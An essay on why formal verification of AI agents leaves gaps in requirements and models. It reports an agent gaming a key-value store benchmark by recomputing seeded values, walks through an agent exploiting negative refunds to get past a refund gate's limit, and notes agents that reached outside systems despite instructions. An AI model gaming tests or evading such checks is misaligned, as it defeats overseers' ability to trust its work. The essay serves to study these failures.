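Krentsel and colleagues define an evaluation gap as the evaluator accepting a program for which the first claim is false. Tests usually leave such a gap, and a sound proof closes it if the trusted base works. A model gap means the second claim is false, and a requirement gap means the third is false. A proof of the first claim can't close either of these gaps because it assumes R and M. A checker would accept the proof about the refund gate even if the company had wanted a limit of 50 dollars. Adding human or AI reviewers doesn't solve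 this if they all work from the same R and M.

A requirement gap can arise when the writer leaves something out, such as whether a database must keep its data after a crash. It can also arise when a phrase like "prioritise VIP traffic" means one thing to the network engineers and another to the billing team, or when two requirements conflict with no indication of which takes priority. People may also change their minds after the writer has finished.

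### The moon over Greenland

The argument dates back at least to *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), presented at a symposium on accidental nuclear war. Smith's example is a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when an American radar station in Greenland reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who assessed the report doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon, which its designers hadn't foreseen. Smith points out that a proof of the software would probably not have revealed the problem, because the program was consistent with a model that left out the moon.

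Smith therefore objected to the phrase "proof of correctness". Such a proof shows that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible, which Smith proposed calling "relative consistency". A failed proof attempt is no more reason to blame the program than the specification. The software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, whom the blogger egdaylight quotes, has since made the same point, and attributes almost all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements.

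One of Smith's examples is a program that splits a number C into two factors. The specification requires numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, a program can return 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is useless. The specification's writer adds that neither number may be 1, and the next version of the program returns −1 and −14. Requiring both numbers to be greater than 1 would exclude this answer too, but then no program could meet the specification when C is prime.

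### The hole in the refund gate

Negative numbers also defeat the refund gate, which accepts Refund(x) for any integer x as long as the recorded total plus x is at most 500. Suppose the agent has already refunded 420 dollars and the payment service ignores requests for negative amounts.

| Request | Gate's check | Recorded total | Money paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier refunds | | 420 | 420 |
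| Refund(−100) | 320 ≤ 500, accepted | 320 | 420 |
| Refund(180) | 500 ≤ 500, accepted | 500 | 600 |

The proof that the recorded total never exceeds 500 still holds, and it covers this sequence because x can be any integer in it. The agent can also go beyond 600 dollars by first requesting Refund(−1,000,000), which lets it pay out another million.

Both gaps contribute to this. The company cares about money, but the rule limits an entry in the gate's records. The model also treats Pay(−100) as if the customer returned 100 dollars, which doesn't happen. An engineer could repair the gate in several ways.

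The simplest repair is to require the gate to refuse any amount below 1, which closes the requirement gap for negative refunds. The model is still wrong about Pay(−100), but that no longer matters because the gate never emits it.

The engineer could instead rewrite the rule to limit p, the money actually paid out. This also closes the requirement gap, but it doesn't fix the gate. To prove anything about p, the engineer needs a model of how payments change it. If the model adds x to p for every integer x, p always equals the recorded total in the model. The new proof therefore succeeds, but the agent can still pay out 600 dollars.

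Another repair is to correct the model so that p rises by x only when x is positive. This closes the model gap for negative amounts, but it has no effect if the rule still concerns only the recorded total. With both changes, the proof fails because the sequence in the table takes p to 600. The problem is now an ordinary bug that a verifier can find, and the engineer then has to fix the code.

Finally, the gate could change its record only when the payment service confirms how much money has moved. The record would then stay at 420 after Refund(−100), which narrows the model gap. But a different payment service might process a negative refund by charging the customer 100 dollars. The record would then be accurate and within the limit even though the agent had taken a customer's money.

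None of these repairs prevents the agent from refunding someone who never bought anything.

### How an agent finds such holes

Krentsel and colleagues describe a similar failure from their own work. An agent had to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves each value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it would have lost a real customer's data because it didn't store the values. The benchmark generated its test values predictably from a starting number, called a seed, so the new version kept the seed and recalculated each value when a test read it.

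Both gaps were open here too. The requirements didn't state that the store must keep whatever values its clients supply, which Krentsel and colleagues admit they hadn't thought to write down, and the model contained only predictable values. Whether a proof would have caught the trick depends on how the task was formalised. The fast version could not be proved to satisfy the rule "for every possible value, the store returns what the client last saved", but it would satisfy a rule that covered only values the benchmark can generate.

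A programmer would be unlikely to write such a store by accident. Suppose one in 10,000 candidate programs exploits a hole. Someone who writes a single program has a 0.01% chance of exploiting it. An agent that tries 10,000 independent candidates has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of producing at least one that does. If exploiting the hole also makes the program six times faster, an agent that keeps the fastest candidate will keep that one.

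The problem is worse with real agents because they don't choose candidates at random. They learn more about what the evaluator rewards from every failed test and benchmark score. Because the same evaluator then judges the result, the search favours programs that satisfy it over those that do what people intended. Agents may also lack a human engineer's sense of which requirements are too obvious to state. Krentsel and colleagues stress that none of this requires deception. A cleaning robot rewarded for the dust it collects might dump dirt on the floor and sweep it up again because doing so raises its score.

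This is an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good guide once people or machines aim at it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that if a system is optimised strongly enough, its score on its objective may rise while the outcome its developer wanted gets worse, and that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. The paper is about training AI systems, whereas a gate doesn't reward the agent. But an agent that has to satisfy as many customers as possible still benefits from getting past the gate. It can learn from each refusal where the limit is, and a negative refund is one of the few requests that allow later ones to succeed.

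### A wrong specification in verified cryptography

Cryptography should be a favourable case, because published standards define exactly what many programs must compute. The American standard FIPS 203 defines ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. The company Cryspen includes ML-KEM in its library Libcrux. Its researchers restated the standard in the verification language F* and set out to prove that their code matches it.

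Bhargavan (2026) wrote for Cryspen on 12 February, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, that nobody had yet found a bug in the library's verified code. The same day, the security firm Symbolic Software published three findings, two of them in the mathematical specification.

The first concerns a step that restores compressed numbers. The standard requires

Decompress(x) = (3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down,

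where d is the number of bits in the compressed number. Adding half the divisor before rounding down gives the nearest whole number. The specification always added 1664, which is the right number for compression, where the divisor is 3329. With d = 1 and x = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 832. Symbolic Software reports that the two disagree on every input for all five values of d that ML-KEM uses. That is true for four of them, but when d is 11 they agree on about two-thirds of inputs.

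The second error is in the encryption formula. ML-KEM switches between two representations of the same data, and the specification added a quantity in one representation to quantities in the other without converting it first. This is roughly like adding a list of a sound's frequencies to a recording of its waveform, which gives a meaningless result.

The third finding is a false lemma, an intermediate step in a proof. It states that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4095, always fit in a single bit. Its author seems to have copied it from a lemma about one-bit numbers.

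According to Symbolic Software, the code that users run was correct in both places where the specification was wrong. An attempt to prove that the code matched the specification should therefore have failed and exposed the errors. But the build settings made F* accept those proofs without checking them, which is also why the false lemma went undetected. If the programmers had made the same mistake in both the code and the specification, the proof would have passed even with full checking.

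Bhargavan's post predates the findings, but it gives Cryspen's general position. Only some of libcrux is verified, the documentation lists which parts, and the rest needs testing and review like any other code. Bhargavan also describes the library as young and still in pre-release, and acknowledges errors in specifications. Over nine years, the developers of HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified code, twice found mistakes in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. Bugs in small unverified parts were more common.

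This is a reasonable account of what verification can offer, but part of it conflicts with Symbolic Software's findings. Bhargavan writes that every change must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it. Symbolic Software found no automated process that ever checked the file containing the false lemma, although Cryspen's documentation listed that file as fully verified. If Symbolic Software read the build files correctly, users had good reason to think Cryspen had checked more than it had.

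The later record is mixed. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a paper from Symbolic Software, counts thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. The same types of failure occur in Amazon's verified cryptography, though the two projects differ considerably in how they document and run their proofs. Another Symbolic Software post (2026) reports that Cryspen fixed two further faults in its digital-signature code in March. Libcrux passed a test suite that Symbolic Software (2026) released that month.

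Errors of this kind become relatively more important as AI takes over the writing of proofs. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) presented proofs about the security of the messaging app Signal. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of the processor. Nobody needs to read the proofs, but the trusted lines are many more than a person can check in an afternoon, and one wrong constant among them could change what the proofs establish.

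### Could writing more close the gap?

Adding clauses to a specification may not make it match what people meant, because it can be too strict as well as too loose. Smith imagines ordering a refrigerator from an outside supplier under a contract that guarantees a satisfactory product. The first draft sets the temperature, power use, cost and volume. It allows a refrigerator that weighs more than a ton or throws things across the room when someone opens the door, which the buyer would reject. It is also too strict, because a good refrigerator fails the temperature clause if its owner unplugs it or puts a running toaster inside.

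For a narrow enough task, the writer can finish the specification. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. If people only want it to output (x + y) mod 256, the rule states this exactly, and the model can include all 65,536 pairs of inputs. This closes both gaps for this property, but they may reopen if someone also cares about the circuit's speed, temperature or power use.

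Most tasks aren't like this. People can often judge a case when they see it without being able to state the rule they're applying. They also learn what they want from experience. A manager may not realise that large refunds need approval until an agent issues one. An AI that predicts people's judgements could be used instead of a complete list, but its predictions might match every past judgement and still be wrong about the next case.

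Economists have studied the same problem in contracts between people. Oliver Hart and John Moore helped develop the theory of incomplete contracts, which assumes that the parties can't describe in advance everything that might matter. When something comes up that the contract doesn't cover, the outcome depends on who has the right to decide. For instance, if the contract leaves out some use of a machine, the machine's owner decides.

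Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that being unable to describe contingencies in advance need not make a contract worse. Suppose a company hires an outside firm to handle complaints. The two sides can't list every kind of complaint, but they can foresee that each will cost some amount to resolve and that resolving it will be worth some amount to the company. Their contract can therefore refer only to these amounts. When a complaint arrives, both sides report the amounts, and a system of fines gives them an incentive to report truthfully. In theory, they do as well as if they had described every complaint beforehand.

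Hart and Moore replied that this works only if the parties can commit not to renegotiate. If carrying out the scheme's penalties would hurt both sides, they will prefer to strike a new deal, and once they expect this, the penalties no longer deter them. In a complicated enough setting, the best contract may then be no better than no contract. Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025) add in *Contractibility Design* that, in practice, a party usually can't win a case merely by showing a loss, so a contract about payoffs still needs evidence of what the other side did.

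Maskin and Tirole's argument is of limited help with AI agents. It suggests that a specification needn't describe every case in advance if the gate can refer new cases to someone as they come up. But Maskin and Tirole assume that the parties can foresee the range of possible payoffs and will respond to fines. The owners of a general-purpose agent may not know what is at stake in a situation they never imagined, and an agent with no money of its own may not respond to fines.

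Corrao and colleagues also explain why people stop adding detail to a contract even when they could continue. In their model, when a contract treats a small range of actions alike, splitting that range brings a benefit at most proportional to t³, where t is the width of the range, but the drafting cost is proportional to t². Halving t cuts the maximum benefit to an eighth but the cost only to a quarter, so beyond some point more precision isn't worth it. The limit on the number of distinctions doesn't depend on the sums at stake in the way one might expect, which helps to explain why billion-dollar contracts use phrases like "reasonable care". By contrast, the cost of gathering evidence afterwards doesn't by itself make the best contract coarse.

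Unlike a court, the refund gate can't interpret "reasonable care". Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who applied the theory of incomplete contracts to AI, consider this the crucial difference. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even if nobody mentioned it, because law and custom supply the missing terms. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock the vase over. They conclude that AI systems need a way to learn and respect such unwritten terms.

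Engineers can prove things about a gate because it applies fixed rules and interprets nothing. The interpretation then has to come from a person or from the agent, whose behaviour nobody has proved anything about.

### Is it impossible to specify harm?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes a stronger claim, that no specification can ever capture harm completely. Let O be the correct answer to whether a situation is harmful, and S the specification. Young's theorem is that

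I(O; S) < H(O).

H(O), the entropy of O, measures in bits how uncertain the answer is before anyone consults the specification. I(O; S), the mutual information, measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. By definition,

I(O; S) = H(O) − H(O | S),

where H(O | S) is the uncertainty that remains. The theorem therefore amounts to the claim that some uncertainty always remains. Young's argument for this is that harm is external to the specification and so contains information that the specification lacks. But that is the conclusion in other words.

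The 8-bit adder tests the theorem. Suppose someone sees two numbers and a proposed sum, and O is whether the sum is wrong. If half the proposed sums are wrong, H(O) is 1 bit. The standard is external in the ordinary sense, because people decided what the circuit should do before anyone wrote its specification. Yet the rule (x + y) mod 256 determines whether each proposed sum is wrong, so the mutual information is also 1 bit and the strict inequality is false. If "external" instead means that the specification doesn't fully capture the concept, addition isn't external, but the theorem is then true by definition and gives no reason to think that harm is external.

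A later version, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), also uses the data processing inequality, by which processing data can't add information about its source. The inequality supports "at most" but not "less than". The paper treats H(O) > 0 as a sign that a concept is ambiguous. A positive H(O) shows only that the answer varies from case to case, as with the adder, which has an entropy of 1 bit but isn't ambiguous.

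The conclusion may still be right about harm, for other reasons. Young's example is an AI system for medical triage that must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and treating one with severe injuries. People who agree on all the facts may disagree about which choice does less harm. A hospital can adopt a rule for such cases, but adding detail to the rule can't make it match what everyone meant, because they didn't all mean the same thing.

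Even so, a gate may not need a complete definition of harm. Young proposes the ratio of I(O; S) to H(O) as a measure of safety, where lower values indicate more dangerous systems. A specification that classifies every action as harmful scores zero because it gives no information about which ones are, yet a gate that enforced it would block every harmful action. The measure treats wrong refusals and wrong permissions as the same kind of error, but a gate's designers can accept many wrong refusals to avoid one wrong permission. Young's own alternative, hardware limits on a machine's speed, force and reach, relies on a similar trade-off.

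### Refusing by default

A gate can refuse every request that no rule permits. Security engineers call this "deny by default", and Krentsel and colleagues recommend it for access rights. It makes any list of rules total, even an empty one, because for every state and action, either a rule permits the action or the gate emits NoEffect.

Corrao and colleagues use a definition of an incomplete contract that makes the same distinction. A contract may set an obligation for every outcome and still be incomplete, because it doesn't set different obligations where that would be better. Default refusal similarly gives the same answer to a fraudulent request and to a sensible one that nobody anticipated.

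Under default refusal, a forgotten action leads to an unnecessary refusal instead of unforeseen harm. But this protects only against actions that no rule permits. The refund gate already refuses everything except refunds, yet it lets Refund(−100) through because the rule permitting refunds is too broad.

The most obvious drawback is lost work. In the tests of FORGE, the stricter of the two policies more than halved the share of tasks that agents completed. Blocking an action can also leave a task half done, for instance if an agent cancels a customer's order and the gate then blocks the refund.

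Refusing a request can cause harm when doing nothing is dangerous. Suppose a water tank is nearly full, and the agent asks to close the inlet valve in a format that the gate doesn't recognise. A gate that only refuses leaves the valve open, and the tank overflows. The gate in the previous section avoids this by closing the valve itself, but its designers could choose that response only because they knew which state of the valve was safe.

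If a gate blocks ordinary work every day, somebody will probably give the agent a broad permission, such as shell access, to stop the complaints. The gate would still be total, but it would enforce much less.

When a request is unfamiliar, it is often better to ask a person. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that an agent that has processed thousands of refunds below 100 dollars should seek guidance before its first four-figure refund. A gate that required guidance for any amount outside the usual range would also have stopped Refund(−100), even if its designers had never thought of negative numbers. It wouldn't stop a fraud made up of ordinary-looking refunds.

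An agent also has to notice that something is unfamiliar before it can ask about it. Krentsel and colleagues cite a review of 141,006 test runs by Claude models. In three of the runs, agents that were told they had no internet access reached the real systems of outside organisations through a misconfigured connection. The agents carried on as if these systems were part of the exercise, and their requirements didn't oblige them to stop when their surroundings contradicted their instructions.

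Every question also takes human attention, which Krentsel and colleagues consider the scarcest resource in the process. If an agent makes 10,000 requests a day and 1% of them are unfamiliar, somebody has to answer 100 questions a day. People who see only the strange cases may get out of practice with the ordinary ones. When nobody is available, Krentsel and colleagues would limit the agent to reversible actions. A refund is hard to take back, so the customer would have to wait for one.

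## How specifications are checked, and what the checks miss

When an agent asks a person about each unfamiliar request, people can repair a rule only one case at a time, while the agent is already at work. Engineers would rather find the faults before it starts, but this has become the slow part of verification because AI has made proofs easy to produce.

Claude agents wrote the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in only 11 days, but the statement they had to prove was short and mathematicians already agreed on it. A short theorem can have a very long proof. The classification of finite simple groups, a result in algebra, has a proof of about 15,000 pages across hundreds of journal articles by more than 100 authors, but Scientific American describes the theorem itself as quite simple.

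According to Anthropic, people wrote one line of the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement of the theorem. A program confirmed that this statement matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The agents wrote about 29,500 intermediate statements and checked one another's, which caught several false ones early. A false intermediate statement could waste the agents' time, but it couldn't make the final theorem wrong, because Lean checks every step of the proof.

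Somebody has to write the formal rule for "don't give away too much money", because no library contains an agreed version. The rule can only be compared with what people want.

### Testing a specification with wrong answers

Lahiri suggests judging a specification by examples, which is possible before anyone has written the program. The method comes from *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024). Each example consists of an input i and a correct output o. The tester then alters the output to get a wrong one, o′, and calculates two measures:

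- The specification is sound if it accepts (i, o) for every example.
- Its completeness is the share of altered pairs (i, o′) that it rejects.

A sound specification never rejects correct behaviour, at least on the examples. This differs from soundness for a gate, which means that nothing forbidden gets through.

Take the two versions of the specification for finding common elements. Neither allows repeats, but the one that reviewers had labelled "strong" has "only if" where the corrected one has "if and only if". For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], they give these verdicts:

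| Output | "Only if" | "If and only if" |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] (correct) | accepts | accepts |
| [2, 3, 4] | rejects | rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | rejects | rejects |
| [2] | accepts | rejects |
| [ ] | accepts | rejects |

Both versions are sound on this example, but the first rejects only two of the four wrong outputs, so its completeness is 50%. In the full evaluation, the measures exposed five problems that the human reviewers had missed: three specifications had the wrong label, and copy-paste errors had made two others inconsistent.

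A low score doesn't always indicate a fault. Both versions also accept [3, 2], which is a good answer if the order doesn't matter. A program that alters outputs automatically can't determine whether the order matters, so somebody has to look at the altered outputs that the specification accepts.

The bigger limitation is that the measures depend on the examples. Suppose an engineer tests the refund gate's rule that the recorded total never exceeds 500 dollars. With 420 dollars already refunded, the correct response to a request for 90 is to refuse. The altered response accepts the request, bringing the total to 510, so the rule rejects that response. The engineer could write a thousand examples like this and get a completeness of 100%.

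One example with Refund(−100) would reveal the hole. The correct response is again to refuse, but the altered response lowers the total to 320, which the rule allows. However, an engineer who thought of negative refunds would probably have written a better rule. Generating the amounts at random would help, since about half of random integers are negative, though a person would still have to supply the correct response to each.

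### Asking users about the unclear cases

Only the user can supply the correct answers, so TiCoder, the system described in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), tries to ask for as few as possible. A language model writes several candidate programs for a request, along with some tests. TiCoder looks for tests that some candidates pass and others fail, and shows them to the user, who answers "yes", "no" or "undefined".

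Suppose a user asks for a program that finds the shared elements of two lists. Given [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], some candidate programs return [2, 2] and others return [2]. If the user says [2, 2] is wrong, TiCoder discards the candidates that keep repeats. It also saves the tests the user approves, to catch later changes that break the program.

In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%, according to Lahiri. The developers also found the work less mentally demanding. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the effect is too large to attribute to chance.

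TiCoder asks the user only about cases where the candidates differ. If a language model wrote ten refund gates and all of them accepted negative amounts, TiCoder would not ask about Refund(−100). Lahiri adds that generating enough candidates takes a lot of computation for large programs. Questions about rules for agents are also harder to answer. Most people can say what two short lists have in common, but it is much harder to judge whether a sequence of fifty tool calls is acceptable.

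### How PocketFlow's specification was written

Moon and Varshney used language models to write the specifications for PocketFlow, the small agent framework they verified. They worried that these specifications could be tautologies, because a language model that reads a program before specifying it may just describe what the program does, and every program satisfies its own description. If the programmer forgot to check file paths, such a specification would leave out the check too.

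They therefore divided the work. In the first step, a model sees the action interface and a template for the kind of property they want, but no code, and writes the safety property. In the next step, a model reads the code and builds the rest of the specification around this property, which it can't change. If P is the property, C the code, R the interface and template, and θ the weights of the language model, then

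I(P; C | R, θ) = 0.

Given R and θ, the property contains no further information about the code. This is true by construction, but it treats whatever the model learned in training as given. PocketFlow's code is public, so the model may have seen it during training.

Each specification must then pass three checks before the final proof attempt. Moon and Varshney call these checks "gates", but they are unrelated to the gate that controls an agent.

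- **Resolution:** Dafny must be able to parse the specification and confirm that its types match, within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity:** the pipeline removes nearly all the content of the invariant and empties the lemmas. The proof must now fail. If it still succeeds, the specification was demanding nothing.
- **Discrimination:** a language model introduces a plausible mistake into the proof file. Again, the proof must fail.

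The second and third checks apply the idea behind Lahiri's completeness to proofs. A specification is useful only if something wrong would violate it.

The pipeline ran four times, on two programs, each with and without the barrier that hides the code. Every specification passed all three checks and Dafny accepted every final proof, but one specification contained a rule that had no effect.

The check went wrong for the program that retrieves documents, whose effects don't match the fields in the template. Suppose the template has a list of files read and a rule that every file on the list must be inside the workspace. When the model didn't have the code, it used an existing field to stand for the program's effect, which gave the rule something to check. When it had the code, it left that field empty because the field didn't fit. An empty list has no files outside the workspace, so the rule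 passed without checking anything.

The three checks missed this because they damage the part of the proof that connects the program to its abstract model. None of them tests whether each safety rule ever applies to anything. Moon and Varshney propose also checking, for each rule, that the program can reach a state where the rule's list is non-empty. This would have caught the empty list, but not a program that recorded only its first retrieval.

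The experiment gives only weak support for hiding the code. For the file-reading program, a model that saw the code also wrote a specification that was not a tautology. For the other program, hiding the code did prevent a vacuous rule, but not for the reason the designers expected. Two programs are too few to show how often either problem occurs.

### Translating a written policy

Many organisations already have written policies, so another approach is to translate these into formal rules. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use a language model to translate them into Cedar, Amazon's policy language. Cedar's tools check the rules for syntax errors, contradictions and vacuity. A second language model judges whether the rules match the original text, and the first model revises the rules in response.

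Mondl and colleagues tested this on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that use electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, but Hong and colleagues had earlier used GPT-5.2 to draft one with 88 rules, and had coded 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues report that their translation covers substantially more of the policy than those 23 rules, but they don't give a number. Of the rules that blocked at least one request in their tests, 15 came from the policy's text and 14 from restrictions in the code of Hong and colleagues' tools.

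Instead of counting rules, they replayed recorded runs and counted how many the new rules would have blocked. When agents with typed tools did ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 94 of the 216 runs in which the agent never tried to change a record. They blocked nearly every run in which an agent did try:

| Tools the agent had | Blocked, ordinary tasks | Blocked, adversarial tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic web requests | 89 of 89 | 34 of 34 |
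| Typed tools | 79 of 84 | 33 of 33 |
| Typed tools and the 23 handwritten rules | 85 of 86 | 32 of 32 |

Mondl and colleagues present the high block rates as a strength. The rates in the right-hand column are desirable, but the rules blocked nearly as many runs on ordinary tasks, where the user had asked for the change. A policy with the single rule "never change a record" would score 100% in every cell. The two rules that fired most, 416 times each, forbid any change until the agent has restated who the patient is and the user has confirmed it. The recorded runs seem to have contained few such confirmations. Mondl and colleagues did not measure how many tasks an agent could finish under their rules, and they acknowledge that developers tend to switch off protections that are too strict.

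In Lahiri's terms, the test measures completeness but not soundness. At least one rule was unsound. The policy allows an agent to mark an order as urgent if the user asks, but an early version of the formal rule always forbade this. Cedar's tools couldn't detect the error, because the rule was well formed, contradicted no other rule and wasn't vacuous. Mondl and colleagues later replaced the rule.

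Translation also adds decisions that aren't in the policy. The policy requires agents to retrieve only what they need, while the formal rule forbids requests for more than 50 records at a time, a threshold its writer chose. An earlier version of the rule listed specific forbidden numbers, so a request for 75 or 1,000 records got through. The code also decides whether a user asked for urgency by searching the conversation for words like "urgent" and "rush". A simple search of this kind would also match "this isn't urgent".

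Four of the policy's eight sections have no formal rules. They cover matters such as how the agent presents clinical reasoning, which a program can't check without judging what a text means.

### Comparing a specification with a running system

When software already exists, recordings of its behavior can serve as examples to check a specification against. This is useful when a language model writes the specification, because models tend to describe a system from their training data instead of the one they were given. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) reports that a leading model, asked to specify a program that uses Raft (a method of keeping copies of data consistent across servers), more or less reproduced the appendix of the original Raft paper.

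Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, applied the method to the payment system of a Thai restaurant he owns. The system has to keep the till, the card terminal and a payment processor in agreement, even when a customer taps a card just as the staff cancel the sale. Dubray recorded 101 steps, each with the state before, an action and the state after. A specification passes a step if it predicts the recorded state after the action exactly.

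He first tested the recordings themselves. Correct handwritten specifications passed all 101 steps, and deleting either of two subtle rules made them fail three steps. Seven language models then each wrote five specifications in each of three formats. Claude Fable 5 got every step right in every format. Mistral's flagship model averaged 97.0% of steps correct in its best format, and all five specifications in that format left out the same rule, which treats a payment as declined if the bank approves only part of it.

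The format mattered much more than the programming language. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 95.8% when it could write a plain function from one state to the next, but scored zero when it had to use a particular JavaScript library's structure. It connected the parts wrongly, so none of its specifications ran.

A perfect score shows that a specification matches the code, including its bugs. In two recorded scenarios, the system took $16.80 for a $21.80 order and marked the order as paid. A specification that required full payment would have lost marks for not matching this behavior.

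Another, less obvious weakness was that the recordings came from an emulator, a program that imitates the processor. When the till sends the same payment twice, the processor replies with an error that identifies the first payment. The restaurant's code looked for the identifier in the field where the emulator put it. Dubray then sent a duplicate to the processor's own test system and found the identifier somewhere else. The code for recovering from duplicates had passed every test but could never have run in practice.

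### When one model writes both the rule and the check

The restaurant's payment code and the emulator shared a mistake because they came from the same project. Claude models wrote the code under Dubray's direction. They also audited it, built the reference specifications and wrote the repairs.

A second reviewer is much less valuable if it tends to miss the same faults as the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of faults. Then only 1% get past both if they miss faults independently, but 10% do if they always miss the same ones, in which case the second review catches nothing new. Real reviewers are somewhere in between, but nobody has measured where two copies of one language model fall.

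The other projects have the same problem. In the PocketFlow pipeline, language models wrote both the specifications and the planted mistakes meant to test them. A model whose rule fails to cover negative refunds is unlikely to plant one as a mistake. Mondl and colleagues used one Gemini model to write rules and another to judge them.

Using a different company's model is a partial remedy. Dubray included three Mistral models for this reason, and the same format was easiest for them as for the Claude models. The Mistral models did worse overall, which could be because they are weaker or because Claude models are better at reading code that a Claude model wrote. Dubray suggests repeating the test on a system written by a person or by another company's model.

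As Krentsel and colleagues point out, even a varied group of reviewers provides no new evidence about what people want or how the world behaves if they all read the same documents. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem all ran on one model, but they could still usefully check one another because a mathematical statement is true or false whatever the reviewers think, and Lean would not have accepted a proof of a false one.

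In Dubray's study, some problems came to light only through outside evidence. One request to the real processor revealed a fault that the whole audit had missed. Another correction came from Dubray, the owner. An early repair had the till refund partial payments automatically, and the model checker found nothing wrong with it, assuming the processor handled repeated refund requests safely. But the till doesn't distinguish between employees, so automatic refunds would have let any of them issue refunds. Dubray wanted to keep that power behind the processor's separate login, but no test could have revealed this because he hadn't yet told anyone.

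If people's attention is scarce, it should go to the specification. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) describes an online banking project run this way. Engineers write and review a specification in ordinary language with a little mathematics, a language model looks for ambiguities and proposes proofs, and the engineers can regenerate the code without reading every line. When the engineers added scheduled and recurring transfers, the description of a transfer grew considerably, but the central invariant and its proof stayed the same. This is encouraging because busy people are unlikely to keep rereading a rule unless it is short and rarely changes.

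### Revising the rule after it fails

Some faults will survive all of this and appear only in use. Krentsel and colleagues propose an "assurance–revision loop" for dealing with them. When a deployed system does something that the responsible people reject, they:

1. save enough evidence to reproduce it;
2. work out whether the fault lies in the program, the requirements, the model of the environment, the evaluator or some other safeguard;
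3. revise whatever was at fault;
4. run the verification again;
5. release the new version gradually, with limits on how much it can affect and a tested way to undo it.

An accountant might notice that the refund gate had let 600 dollars go out against a limit of 500. The log would contain the request for −100. Because the code followed its rule, the fault would be in the requirements and the model, and the engineers would fix both before running the proof again.

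Repeating the verification after repairs matters because repairs can cause new faults. Dubray's audit found seven ways in which the payment system mishandled failures, and the first repairs stopped all seven. Rechecking the system revealed that it could still record a partial payment before rejecting it, which left the accounts wrong. Fixing that exposed a related fault in a routine that the first repairs had added.

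Researchers can also derive new rules from failures. *PrefixGuard* (2026) derives five rules for a retail agent from 94 failed runs. One requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer owns. The researchers had to narrow another after finding a legitimate exception, exchanging an item for an identical one. They then checked the rules on 359 runs, but these included the 94 used to derive them, so the results don't show how well the rules would catch new failures. The refund rule also allows any refund when the monitor lacks data on which payment methods are involved.

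Rules that people add in this way can accumulate until they conflict. Krentsel and colleagues point to the expert systems of earlier decades, whose handwritten rules became inconsistent and expensive to maintain. They recommend recording why each rule exists and when to withdraw it. For instance, a rule that doubles a waiting time because a service is slow should be withdrawn once the service is fixed.

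The loop relies on failures to reveal problems, so it works best when failures are frequent and do little harm. Gradual release is meant to limit the harm, but it can easily miss rare failures. If an agent makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 requests, a trial of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). After full release, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would make the mistake about once a day. This is tolerable for small refunds, and somebody would soon notice.

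Some mistakes are not tolerable, such as deleting the only copy of a patient's records or releasing a dangerous organism. To be 95% confident that such a mistake happens less than once in a million requests, engineers would need about three million trials without one, under conditions that match real use. They can run that many by replaying old requests in a simulator, but the result then depends on the simulator, and Dubray's emulator shows how that can go wrong. Krentsel and colleagues would require a person's explicit approval for every irreversible action. Approval helps only if the person can recognise the mistake in advance, with no earlier failure to learn from. When approval isn't reliable enough, the safest course is to leave the action out of the agent's interface.
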